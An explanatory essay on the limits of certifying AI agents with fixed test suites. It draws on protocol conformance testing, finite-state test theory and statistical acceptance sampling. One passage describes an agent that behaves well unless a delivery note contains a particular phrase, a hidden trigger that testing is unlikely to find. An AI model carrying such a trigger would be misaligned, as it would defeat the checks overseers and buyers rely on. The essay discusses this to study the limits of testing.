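# Why fixed test suites cannot certify AI agents the way they certify protocol implementations

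## What a conformance certificate asserts and how AI agents differ

Conformance testing checks whether a product does what a written standard requires. Standards bodies and industry groups use it mostly for products that must work with other makers' equipment, such as phones and network devices. A laboratory runs a fixed test suite, a list of test cases chosen in advance and applied unchanged to every product, and each case ends in a verdict. If the verdicts are good, a certifying body may issue a certificate, a public statement that a named product met stated requirements. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks over several steps, increasingly have to work with other firms' products too, which raises the question of whether the same procedure could certify them.

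### One rule, one test, one certificate

The network command ping sends a device a short message, called an Echo Request, and waits for an answer. *Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMPv6) for the Internet Protocol Version 6* (Conta, 2006) requires every device that uses IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, to answer with an Echo Reply that returns the data in the request "entirely and unmodified".

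The matching test case is number v6LC.5.1.2 in the *Core Protocols Test Specification* (2024), published by the IPv6 Forum, an industry group that promotes IPv6. The tester connects the device to a router, and a test machine sends an Echo Request to the device's local address. The device must reply to the test machine from the address the request went to, with a valid checksum (a number computed from the message that lets the receiver detect damage). Six further parts try other kinds of address, and in two of them the device must not reply. The device fails the test unless the tester sees the expected behaviour at every step.

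The test case checks for a reply, the right addresses and a valid checksum, but it doesn't compare the returned data with the data sent. A device that scrambled the data and then computed a fresh checksum would pass every step while breaking the rule.

A product that passes 100% of the conformance and interoperability checks gets a logo and an ID number, according to the IPv6 Ready Logo Program's *Application Steps*. The simplest form of the certificate is an entry in the program's public list. Entry 02-C-003368, approved on September 10, 2026, names the vendor (Axis Communications), the product (Axis network devices), the product version (12.11) and the version of the conformance tests (5.1.4). It asserts that this version of the product passed that version of the tests. Buyers want a broader assurance that the device they install will still respond months later, whatever system contacts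 it.

### The framework behind the test

Much formal protocol testing follows ISO/IEC 9646, an international framework for writing test cases, running them and reporting the results. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994) sets out the general concepts, and the International Telecommunication Union approved a counterpart in April 1995, which ITU (1995) lists as in force. Test authors write the cases in TTCN (now short for Testing and Test Control Notation), a language made for the purpose. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, also maintains conformance suites for the tools that run TTCN, and its *TTCN-3 Conformance Test Suites* lists a 2024 edition for the core language.

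Before testing starts, the supplier fills in an implementation conformance statement. ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes this as a checklist of the capabilities in the standard, and the laboratory uses it to select the test cases that apply. The Java programming language has a similar arrangement, although it is not a protocol. A Java specification comes with a test suite called a Technology Compatibility Kit, which an implementation must pass before its maker can claim conformance.

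According to the ISO/IEC framework, passing a conformance suite cannot guarantee that two products will work together, because exhaustive testing of most protocols is impractical and testing can detect errors but cannot show their absence. Conformance testing does not cover performance, robustness or reliability. It also does not include certification, which is an administrative step that may follow. Passing the suite gives confidence that the product has the required capabilities and behaves correctly "in representative instances of communication".

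### Four assumptions

That confidence comes from one laboratory session. To extend it to the years a product spends in use, a buyer has to make four more assumptions, which are mostly reasonable for protocol software.

**A repeated test gives the same verdict.** ISO/IEC calls this repeatability and defines it for runs on the same implementation under the same conditions. ITU tutorial slides list "Test the product only once" as an objective and "Same test verdicts for same tests" as one of the means. The framework supports repeatability by requiring that a test case be able to start and finish in an idle state, where nothing left over from earlier cases affects the product.

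**The product shipped is the product tested.** Version 12.11 of a device's software is a fixed file, and every customer gets a copy of it. However, the logo programme lets a vendor write in to update the version number on a listing. Since November 30, 2024, the list of core-protocol logos has shown only those earned under version 5.0.0 or later of the test plan, so vendors with older logos have to reapply to stay listed.

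**A finite list of cases represents the requirements.** *Validation of protocol specifications using the ETSI approach* (Schmitting, 2011) gives the usual ratio as one test per requirement. Ping shows why one test can be enough. Conta sets no limit on the amount of data in an Echo Request, so nobody could list every possible request. But a normal responder copies the data back without acting on its meaning, so if it handles one 1,400-byte payload correctly, it will very probably handle another of the same size.

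**Conformity to the standard stands in for working with every partner.** This is the weakest of the four even for protocols. Schmitting warns that conformance testing may not prove that a product works with others. ETSI's *Interoperability Testing* describes a separate test that connects at least two systems and checks that they work end to end. ETSI's *interoperability best practices handbook* allows a certificate to rest on either kind of test or on both, and the IPv6 logo requires both. Even then, nobody tests a new device with every other device on the market. Certification relies on the standard for the untested pairings, and it can do so because the standard fixes most of what each side may send in reply.

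### What an AI agent is made of

An agent is a language model combined with written instructions, tools such as a calendar or a database, a memory that carries information from one step or session to the next, and control software. The control software passes text to the model, runs any tool call in the model's output, and feeds the result back to the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop that can run for dozens or hundreds of steps, and calls the record of those steps the trajectory. When agents fix reported problems in software projects, trajectories often exceed 40 steps, and a misunderstanding in the first step may only become apparent near the end.

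The model itself produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

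$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", and "Tuesday" scores 2 points higher. The model produces "Tuesday" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 73% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model in theory always picks the higher-scoring token, though hosted models can vary even then because of how their servers do the arithmetic. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early on can change the rest of a run.

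### Agreeing a delivery slot

Suppose a trade body publishes a standard for booking deliveries. It defines three messages: propose, accept and decline. Each message carries an order number, a date, start and end times, and an optional free-text note. An acceptance must repeat the slot it accepts. A furniture maker's agent has forty desks to deliver to a retailer, whose agent manages the loading dock. The agents come from different firms and run on different models.

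A laboratory tests the retailer's agent by proposing Tuesday from 14:00 to 16:00, when the dock calendar shows no space until 15:00. On the first run the agent proposes 15:00 to 17:00 instead. On the second it suggests Wednesday morning, and on the third it accepts 14:00 and double-books the dock. The first two responses are both sensible, so a test that expected only one of them would wrongly fail the other. Huo and colleagues say that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request can have a range of acceptable responses.

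The agent did not change between those runs, so the test is not repeatable. If the agent makes this mistake one time in twenty, a single run has a 95% chance of passing it. When a run does fail, Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, chance in sampling or something in the environment. An agent that remembers yesterday's haggling is also not in an idle state. The tester can wipe its memory first, but the laboratory is then testing a blank agent that customers will never use.

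It is harder to notice when the second assumption fails. The retailer probably rents its model from a provider, who may change the model without announcing it or changing its name. Retail staff edit the agent's instructions whenever the dock's hours change, and the calendar vendor ships its own updates. Any of these changes can alter which slots the agent accepts. A certificate could list every component and version the retailer knows about, but that list might be out of date within weeks.

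The furniture maker's agent might write in the note field that the driver can come before three only if someone moves the blue trailer. The note can contain anything, like the data in a ping, but the retailer's agent acts on what the note means, while a ping responder ignores what its data means. A good answer to one note is therefore weak evidence that the agent will answer another well, or even the same request worded differently. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested adequately. Teams instead make their own judgments for each project, such as which edge cases to cover and how many failures to tolerate.

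Finally, the two agents fail when they work together, even though each passed in the laboratory against the tester's scripted partner. The retailer has instructed its agent to treat a slot as firm only after the other side has accepted it twice. The furniture maker's agent takes a request for a second acceptance as a sign that something has gone wrong, and proposes a new slot. The agents repeat this exchange until one of them reaches its step limit, although every message they send is valid.

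The standard should have said when a booking becomes binding, as a standards engineer would point out. But firms use agents for this work because they want to leave some of the negotiation open, and each developer's model and instructions determine how an agent handles whatever the standard doesn't specify. Tighter rules would leave less to the agent, and rules that settled everything would remove most of the reason to use one.

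### Valid messages and sensible conduct

Almost everything that went wrong at the loading dock went wrong inside well-formed messages. A fixed suite is good at checking the form. Does each message carry an order number? Does the end time come after the start time? Does an acceptance repeat the slot? A few lines of code can settle each of these from the messages alone. If ordinary software also builds and checks the messages, the answers will be about as repeatable as the answer to a ping. (If the model writes the raw messages itself, their form can vary from run to run too, which is a good reason to put ordinary software in between.)

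A fixed suite cannot certify an agent's conduct in the same way, though not always because conduct is hard to judge. Testers use the term test oracle for whatever decides if an observed output is acceptable, whether a rule, a reference answer or a judge. For double-booking, the oracle is a simple calendar check, but a fixed suite cannot assure that the agent will avoid double-booking on the next run or when a request is worded differently. For other conduct, such as whether the agent gave up a convenient slot too readily, even the oracle is in doubt. The final message can also mislead. If an agent accepts a free slot without opening the calendar, only the trajectory shows that it was lucky. Huo and colleagues argue for testing trajectories directly because many failures are visible nowhere else.

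There are four main positions on what to do about this. One is to certify only the fixed software around the model, including its message handling and permission checks, and not the model's conduct. Another is to certify conduct statistically, with a certificate that gives a success rate over a stated population of situations and the risk that the verdict is wrong. Advocates of continuous re-certification expect every verdict to go out of date, so they would repeat the tests after a change, after a set time, or when monitoring detects a shift. A certifier could combine this re-testing with statistical claims. The most sceptical view is that a certificate should not rest on behavioural tests at all, however useful those tests are to developers.

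## What a finite test suite can prove in theory

The ISO/IEC framework states that testing can detect errors but cannot show their absence. Theorists have found one exception. If a finite-state machine can express the standard, and the tester knows the largest number of states the product could have, a finite list of tests can prove that the product responds correctly to every sequence of inputs.

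A finite-state machine models a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to a next state. In a deterministic machine, the current state and the input determine both. Protocol software fits this model fairly well. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) mentions a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP software with 55 states and 13 inputs.

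### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) independently worked out the standard way to build such a list, now called the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* that the tester first derives two sets of input sequences from the specification. The state cover, $P$, contains a sequence leading to each state, including the empty sequence for the starting state. The characterisation set, $W$, contains sequences chosen so that any two different states produce different outputs for at least one of them.

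If the specification has $n$ states and the product has at most $m$, the test suite is

$$T = P \cdot I^{\le m-n+1} \cdot W$$

where $I$ is the set of inputs and $I^{\le j}$ means every string of at most $j$ inputs. In words, the tester goes to a state, tries every short string of inputs from there, and then applies $W$ to check where the product has ended up. The first input in the string exercises each transition in the specification. The remaining $m-n$ inputs search for states that the product has and the specification lacks.

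A turnstile, adapted from an example in Vaandrager and Melse, is either locked or unlocked, and its inputs are a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it with no visible response, and a second coin changes nothing. A push turns the bar if the turnstile is unlocked, letting one person through and locking it again. If it is locked, the bar stays shut. The state cover is the empty sequence plus a single coin, and $W$ needs only a push, because the bar turns only in the unlocked state.

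If the tester knows the product has at most two states, the formula gives five tests. Two of these are the opening steps of longer tests in the set, so the tester only has to run the other three.

| Test | Correct response | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | shut, shut | a push leaves a locked turnstile locked |
| coin, coin, push | nothing, nothing, turns | a second coin leaves it unlocked |
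| coin, push, push | nothing, turns, shut | a coin unlocks it, and going through locks it again |

Any two-state product that passes these three tests will always match the specification. It responds to a push one way at the start and another way after a coin, so it must be in a different state each time, and those are its only two states. The tests then check which state a coin and a push lead to from each one.

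Suppose a manufacturer builds a turnstile that counts coins, so that two coins let two people through. It has three states and passes all three tests. A tester who had allowed for three states would have run six tests, including coin, coin, push, push. This product fails that test because the bar turns on the last push, when it should stay shut.

For the turnstile, the number of tests is $3 \times 2^{m-n}$, so it doubles with each extra state the tester allows for. Ten extra states take 3,072 tests and twenty take about 3.1 million. Growth is faster with more inputs, because each extra state multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs. For the FreeBSD model, the method needs at least 661 tests if the tester allows for no extra states, about 112,000 for two, and 245 million for five.

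### Combination locks

The tester cannot simply drop the limit on the number of states, as a short proof by Vaandrager and Melse shows. Any finite suite has a longest test, say of $N$ inputs. A product that follows the specification for $N$ inputs and then deviates from it would pass every test.

A cleverer method would not avoid the exponential growth. Edward Moore introduced an example that shows why in 1956, the combination lock. Suppose a turnstile works normally, except that one series of 20 coins and pushes, entered straight after a reset, leaves the bar open for good. A tester who doesn't know the series can do no better than try all $2^{20}$ possibilities, about a million. In general, a fault behind a code of $L$ symbols, with $k$ symbols to choose from, can take $k^L$ tests to find. The lock adds only about $L$ states to the product, so a few million tests for 20 extra states are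 close to unavoidable.

The limit therefore has to come from outside the tests. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the product. Vaandrager and Melse think testers who cannot look inside a product usually have no sensible way to keep that number small, since each additional yes/no variable in the software could double the number of states.

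Vaandrager and Melse address this by limiting how deep a fault can lie. They prove that the W-method catches every fault in a much larger class of products, as long as every extra state can be reached from a state in the state cover with a few arbitrary inputs. With a limit of two inputs, the class for the FreeBSD model includes products with up to 9,309 states. Combination locks with long codes still fall outside it. They also cite some evidence that these suites are useful when the assumptions are wrong. Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in an airbag controller and a train-style speed monitor, and found that W-method suites beat random testing even on faults outside the class they were designed for.

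Another way to keep the suite small is to assume something about the product's structure. In *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) use the example of a coffee machine with four inputs, including a tea button that never dispenses anything. The W-method, allowing for two extra states, produces 112 tests from their partial model of the machine. If the tester assumes that the tea and espresso buttons never lead to new states, 12 tests remain. But the authors acknowledge that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot check whether such an assumption holds.

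For an AI agent, the same arithmetic gives numbers far too large to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent on real hardware is technically a finite-state machine, so its number of states has a limit. But its state includes the text it has read so far, so that limit is at least as large as the number of prompts, which makes it useless for testing.

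The size of the input space alone doesn't determine whether a finite test suite is enough. There are about $10^{3371}$ ping payloads of 1,400 bytes, but testing one is usually enough because a responder doesn't act on the data. The dock agent, however, acts on the contents of a delivery note. An agent that books sensibly unless a note contains one particular phrase is a combination lock, and a tester who has never seen the phrase is unlikely to find it by chance.

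### Specifications that allow several answers

Unlike the turnstile, which has one correct response to each input, the retailer's dock agent may have several. Conformance theory has dealt with such cases for decades. Tretmans's *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* begins with the test hypothesis, the assumption that the product behaves like some formal model, which the tester doesn't have to know. The theory then has to define how this unknown model must relate to the specification.

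Tretmans's best-known answer is a relation called ioco, short for input-output conformance. A trace is a record of the inputs and outputs so far. After any trace that the specification allows, the outputs that the product might produce next must all be among those that the specification permits:

$$\text{out}(\text{product after } \sigma) \subseteq \text{out}(\text{specification after } \sigma) \quad \text{for every specified trace } \sigma$$

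Silence counts as an output here, so a product may stay silent only where the specification allows it. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) gives the example of a machine with one button and two drinks, coffee and tea. If the specification allows either drink after the button is pressed, a machine that switches between them at random conforms, and so does one that serves only tea.

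The booking standard could work the same way. After a proposal, the retailer's agent may accept, decline or propose another slot. An agent that accepts on one run and proposes another slot on the next conforms to that rule, but one that never replies does not. An agent that declines every proposed delivery also conforms, because ioco restricts what a product may do without requiring it to use all of its options.

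A suite is sound if it fails only incorrect products, and exhaustive if every incorrect product fails at least one of its tests. Tretmans gives an algorithm for generating tests from a specification and proves that the resulting suite is both. However, an exhaustive suite is usually infinite. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (Simao and Petrenko, 2014) points out that the usual procedure chooses at random between stopping, sending an input and waiting for an output, and that the tester cannot tell when the suite is complete. The paper shows that a finite complete suite is possible under certain conditions. The tester must limit the faults under consideration, as with the W-method, and the product must process any waiting input before it produces an output. An agent that sends its reply while a new message is waiting would break the second condition.

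If the dock agent double-books one time in twenty, a test reveals this only on the runs where it happens. When outputs vary like this, theorists must also assume that repeating a test enough times will reveal every output the product can produce. This is reasonable for a fixed agent that starts each run from the same conditions, but the tester needs statistics to work out how many runs are enough.

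Some standards also require randomness. When two devices on a shared Ethernet cable transmit at the same moment, each waits either zero or one time slots, with equal probability, before trying again. A device that always waited zero slots would satisfy ioco because everything it did would be permitted, but two such devices would keep colliding.

A probabilistic extension called pioco handles this by putting probabilities into the specification. The tester runs each test many times, and the device fails if it ever produces a forbidden output or if its frequencies stray too far from the specified ones. The usual check on the frequencies is the chi-squared statistic:

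$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Out of 1,000 first collisions, the Ethernet device should choose each of the two possible waits about 500 times. A split of 520 to 480 gives a chi-squared value of 1.6, and a split of 560 to 440 gives 14.4. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of failing a correct device, the cut-off is 3.84, so a device with the first split passes and one with the second fails. The chance of passing a faulty device falls towards zero as the number of runs grows. Where the specification leaves a choice open without giving probabilities, the tester first finds the way of making that choice that best explains the results, then applies the check.

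So an agent's varying output does not by itself rule out conformance testing. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to nondeterministic automata, in which one input can lead to several next states. But all of this work starts from a formal specification, and the finite suites also need a limit on the possible faults.

The loading dock has only a partial specification. The trade body could write its three message types as a formal model, and ioco tests would then work well for checking which message may follow which. It could not formally model a requirement that an agent shouldn't give up a convenient slot too readily, let alone attach a probability to it. It also could not put a useful limit on where a fault might lie in somebody else's language model.

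### Judging answers without a specification

Without a formal specification, the tester needs some other oracle. Huo and colleagues consider this problem especially acute for agents, because whether an answer is acceptable can depend on how the user phrased the request, what steps the agent took and who is asking. A product manager and a technical lead may need different replies to the same question. A strict check will fail some good answers, and loosening it will let some bad ones pass.

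Property-based testing avoids this problem by replacing the expected answer with a rule that every answer must obey. A program then generates large numbers of inputs to try to break the rule. For the dock agent, the rule might be that it never accepts a slot that overlaps an existing booking. The program could generate thousands of calendars and proposals, and nobody would have to decide in advance how the agent should reply to each. This improves on a fixed list of cases, but it still samples only the kinds of input that the program was written to generate. A program that only fills in dates and times will not produce the blue trailer case.

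A metamorphic test compares the answers to two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. If the tester moves the proposal and every booking in the calendar forward by a week, the agent's answer should move forward by a week too. If the tester adds another booking, the agent should not become more willing to accept the original slot. The tester can also reword a request without changing its meaning, a comparison researchers have often used on language models. Because an agent may answer the same request differently on two runs, the tester has to compare rates over many runs rather than single answers.

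The agent that declines every delivery would pass nearly all of these tests, because it never double-books and its answers are consistent. A tester who noticed this could add a rule that the agent must accept a proposal when the dock is free and there is no other reason to decline. Adding such rules amounts to writing the missing specification piece by piece, and the agent's behavior remains untested where no rule covers it. Huo and colleagues see property-based and metamorphic testing as useful foundations, but say that no comprehensive framework yet manages nondeterminism across an agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and environment.

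Covering arrays address a different problem, which is that conditions can combine in too many ways to test them all. Suppose ten yes/no conditions might affect a booking, such as whether the dock is full, whether the order is urgent and whether the note is in French. These can combine in 1,024 ways. Many software faults depend on only one or two conditions, so a tester may settle for testing every pair of conditions in all four of its yes/no combinations, which takes only six well-chosen tests.

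Pairwise testing requires far fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions, and it suits the structured parts of an agent's task. It will not reliably catch a fault that occurs only when three conditions are present together. The tester also has to list the conditions beforehand, which is easy for the fields of a form and very hard for free text. An agent may also behave differently when a test is repeated, so passing once with each pair does not show that it would pass again.

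### How much testing is enough

For the turnstile, the exact answer is three tests if the product has no more than two states. Developers of ordinary software rarely have an exact answer, but they have agreed measures. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at its decision points that they exercise. The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted bugs that they catch.

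None of these transfers well to an agent. The control software may be little more than a loop around the model, so a tester could run every line of it with a handful of bookings and learn almost nothing about which slots the agent will accept. This makes it hard to fix the lack of an accepted adequacy standard that Huo and colleagues report. They suggest measuring how much of an agent's behaviour the tests have exercised, for example which tools it used and in what order, what was in its memory, and what it changed in the systems around it. Any such measure would also have to allow for chance.

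Huo and colleagues list a formal measure of this kind as an open research problem. In the meantime, they advise organisations to report figures such as the variety of trajectories and the range of failure types their tests covered. A buyer would learn more from those figures than from a pass rate alone. But each organisation would have to decide for itself what counts as a different trajectory or type of failure, so a certifying body could not use the figures to compare vendors' agents or set a common pass mark.

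## How many trials a statistical acceptance criterion needs

A dock agent that double-books only occasionally will usually pass a single test. A laboratory therefore needs to require that the agent succeed with probability at least $\theta$ on a test distribution, meaning a stated population of situations from which the laboratory draws its test cases. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for re-testing agents after a change, adopts this kind of requirement and adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for when there have been too few trials to tell.

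The laboratory then needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding from the sample results whether to accept the agent, reject it or continue testing. The number of trials needed depends mostly on how rare a failure the certificate has to rule out.

### Samples without failures

The simplest criterion is to run $n$ trials and accept the agent only if it passes all of them. An agent that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the laboratory will tolerate a chance $\alpha$ of accepting such an agent, it sets the two equal and solves for $n$:

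$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials, 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about 3 million. When $p$ is small, the number of trials is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent that fails 1% of the time or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. It is not the probability that an agent with 299 straight passes fails less than 1% of the time.

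The rule also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 trials, half the rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would have to fail only about once in 5,800 trials.

### Samples with failures

A laboratory that wants to allow some failures can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. Suppose the agent fails $k$ times in $n$ trials. The upper limit is the failure rate $p_U$ at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

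$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With no failures, this reduces to the earlier formula. One failure in 299 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The laboratory needs 473 trials to rule out a 1% failure rate with one failure, and 628 with two.

The certifier has to choose one of these plans in advance. If it extends a 299-trial test by 174 trials, to 473, whenever it sees exactly one failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time gets two chances to pass, and its probability of acceptance rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

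A two-sided interval adds a lower limit in the same way, usually with 2.5% at each end. An agent that fails 5 times in 50 trials has an observed success rate of 90%, but the interval for its true rate runs from about 78% to 97%. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time at any sample size, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary. Bhardwaj mostly uses a narrower approximation, the Wilson interval, and keeps Clopper-Pearson for formal guarantees.

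### Two ways to be wrong

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a delivery of parts after inspecting only some of them. With AI agents, the buyer risks accepting an agent that misses the requirement (false acceptance), and the supplier risks the rejection of an agent that meets it (false rejection). A sampling plan has to include two quality levels, one that should nearly always pass and one that should nearly always fail, and an error rate for each.

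Suppose an agent with 95% success should pass, one with 90% should fail, and each error may happen at most 5% of the time. A plan of 300 trials that allows up to 21 failures achieves this. The operating characteristic curve of a plan shows the chance of acceptance at every true success rate. Some points on the curve for this plan are:

| True success rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 97% | over 99.9% |
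| 95% | 95% |
| 94% | 81% |
| 93% | 56% |
| 91% | 13% |
| 90% | 5% |

Between 90% and 95%, the verdict depends heavily on luck. The laboratory can narrow this range, but the number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. Separating 95% from 94% with the same error rates takes about 5,600 trials.

### Stopping early

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which needs fewer trials on average. After each trial, the tester updates a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the agent's success rate is 95%, divided by their probability if it is 90%. A pass multiplies the ratio by $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.056, and a failure halves it, since $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. With both error rates at 5%, the tester accepts the agent when the ratio reaches $0.95/0.05 = 19$, rejects it when the ratio falls to $1/19$, and otherwise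 runs another trial.

An unbroken run of 55 passes is enough to accept the agent, since $\ln 19 / \ln 1.056$ is about 54.5. Each failure halves the likelihood ratio, and it takes about 13 more passes to undo that. Five failures in a row at the start are enough to reject the agent.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 160 trials for an agent with 95% success and 130 for one with 90%, roughly half of what the fixed plan needs. An agent with 99% success needs only about 63. Agents near 93% take the longest, about 230 trials on average and sometimes far more. A laboratory will usually set a maximum number of trials, and Bhardwaj's inconclusive verdict suits an agent that reaches it. Unlike the tester who added 174 trials after a failure, Wald's tester can check the results after every trial, because the thresholds already account for repeated checks.

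### New tasks or more runs

All these calculations assume that each trial is an independent draw from the test distribution, but a laboratory with a fixed suite is likely to write a few dozen tasks and run each one many times.

Tasks differ in difficulty. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the agent's true success rate from one task to another, and $\sigma_w$ the typical standard deviation between runs of the same task. With $T$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

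$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{TK}$$

More runs per task shrink the second term but not the first. With 26 tasks and a between-task standard deviation of 0.35, the first term alone gives a standard error of $0.35/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.07. If the agent's average success rate is 75%, the standard error is 0.085 with one run per task, 0.070 with ten and 0.069 with a hundred. Even after those 2,600 runs, the laboratory would know the success rate only to within about 13 percentage points. If it had run 2,600 different tasks once each, the margin would be less than 2 points.

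A perfect score can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the agent always fails in 5% of situations, perhaps those where the note contains a condition, and never fails in the rest. A set of 26 randomly chosen tasks has a 26% chance of including none of those situations. The agent would then pass every run, however many there were, and the failure-free formula would wrongly give a failure rate close to zero.

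Repeated runs still show how erratic the agent is on a particular task. They can also be good value when tasks are expensive to write. In the 75% example, if a new task costs as much as a hundred runs, the most efficient split is about seven runs per task. If the certificate covers only those 26 tasks, the first term disappears, but few buyers will want an agent for only those tasks.

The laboratory also has to draw its tasks from the right population. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that software reliability is always specific to a particular environment and can vary considerably between users. A retailer whose suppliers write long notes in three languages needs a different test distribution from one whose suppliers leave the field blank.

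### From one trial to many

A low failure rate per trial can still make a failure likely over many bookings. At 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent bookings is 63%. If the agent can build on its earlier attempts, the calculation also depends on what it retains from them.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be concluded when an agent fails every trial in a test of dangerous capabilities, where success by the agent is the bad outcome. In one example, a dangerous task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten trials of each stage. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, a direct calculation shows that the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent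 keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

Both figures assume that the success rates measured in testing are upper limits on the rates in deployment, whatever has happened to the agent beforehand. This is a strong assumption for an agent with a memory, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not check it.

### Ultra-high reliability

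Some systems need failure rates so low that no realistic amount of testing could demonstrate them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

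Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a run without failures should make an observer believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software has run for time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. Before an observer can put the chance of a billion failure-free hours at 50%, they must watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure.

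Fixing the faults that testing reveals does not get around this. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to failure that the software had reached, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

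Taking a majority vote among several versions of a program relies on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from agents that share a language model.

Testing can take far less time when a system receives inputs rarely, which may matter for agents. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. They consider this optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer over each input and the tester also has to judge every answer. But a dock agent may handle only a few bookings a day, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies of it at once. Money would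 then be a bigger obstacle than time. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 3 million trials would cost $15 million to $45 million.

Most agents will not need such extreme reliability, and designers can often build systems so that the software doesn't need it even if the whole system does. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the system needed. About 30,000 failure-free trials would support a claim that software meets the one-in-10,000 rate.

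### Counting miles

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this argument. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the failure-free formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

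Waymo has now driven about that first distance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 271 million driverless miles, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) dates that total to the end of June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and the mileage alone does not show whether there were any. By the Clopper-Pearson calculation, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

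The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's count of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. With an 82% reduction, that implies roughly 185 crashes where about 1,025 would have been expected, a difference far too large to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

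The comparison with humans may be less certain than the crash counts. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that human crash rates vary a lot with conditions and that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their vehicles look safer.

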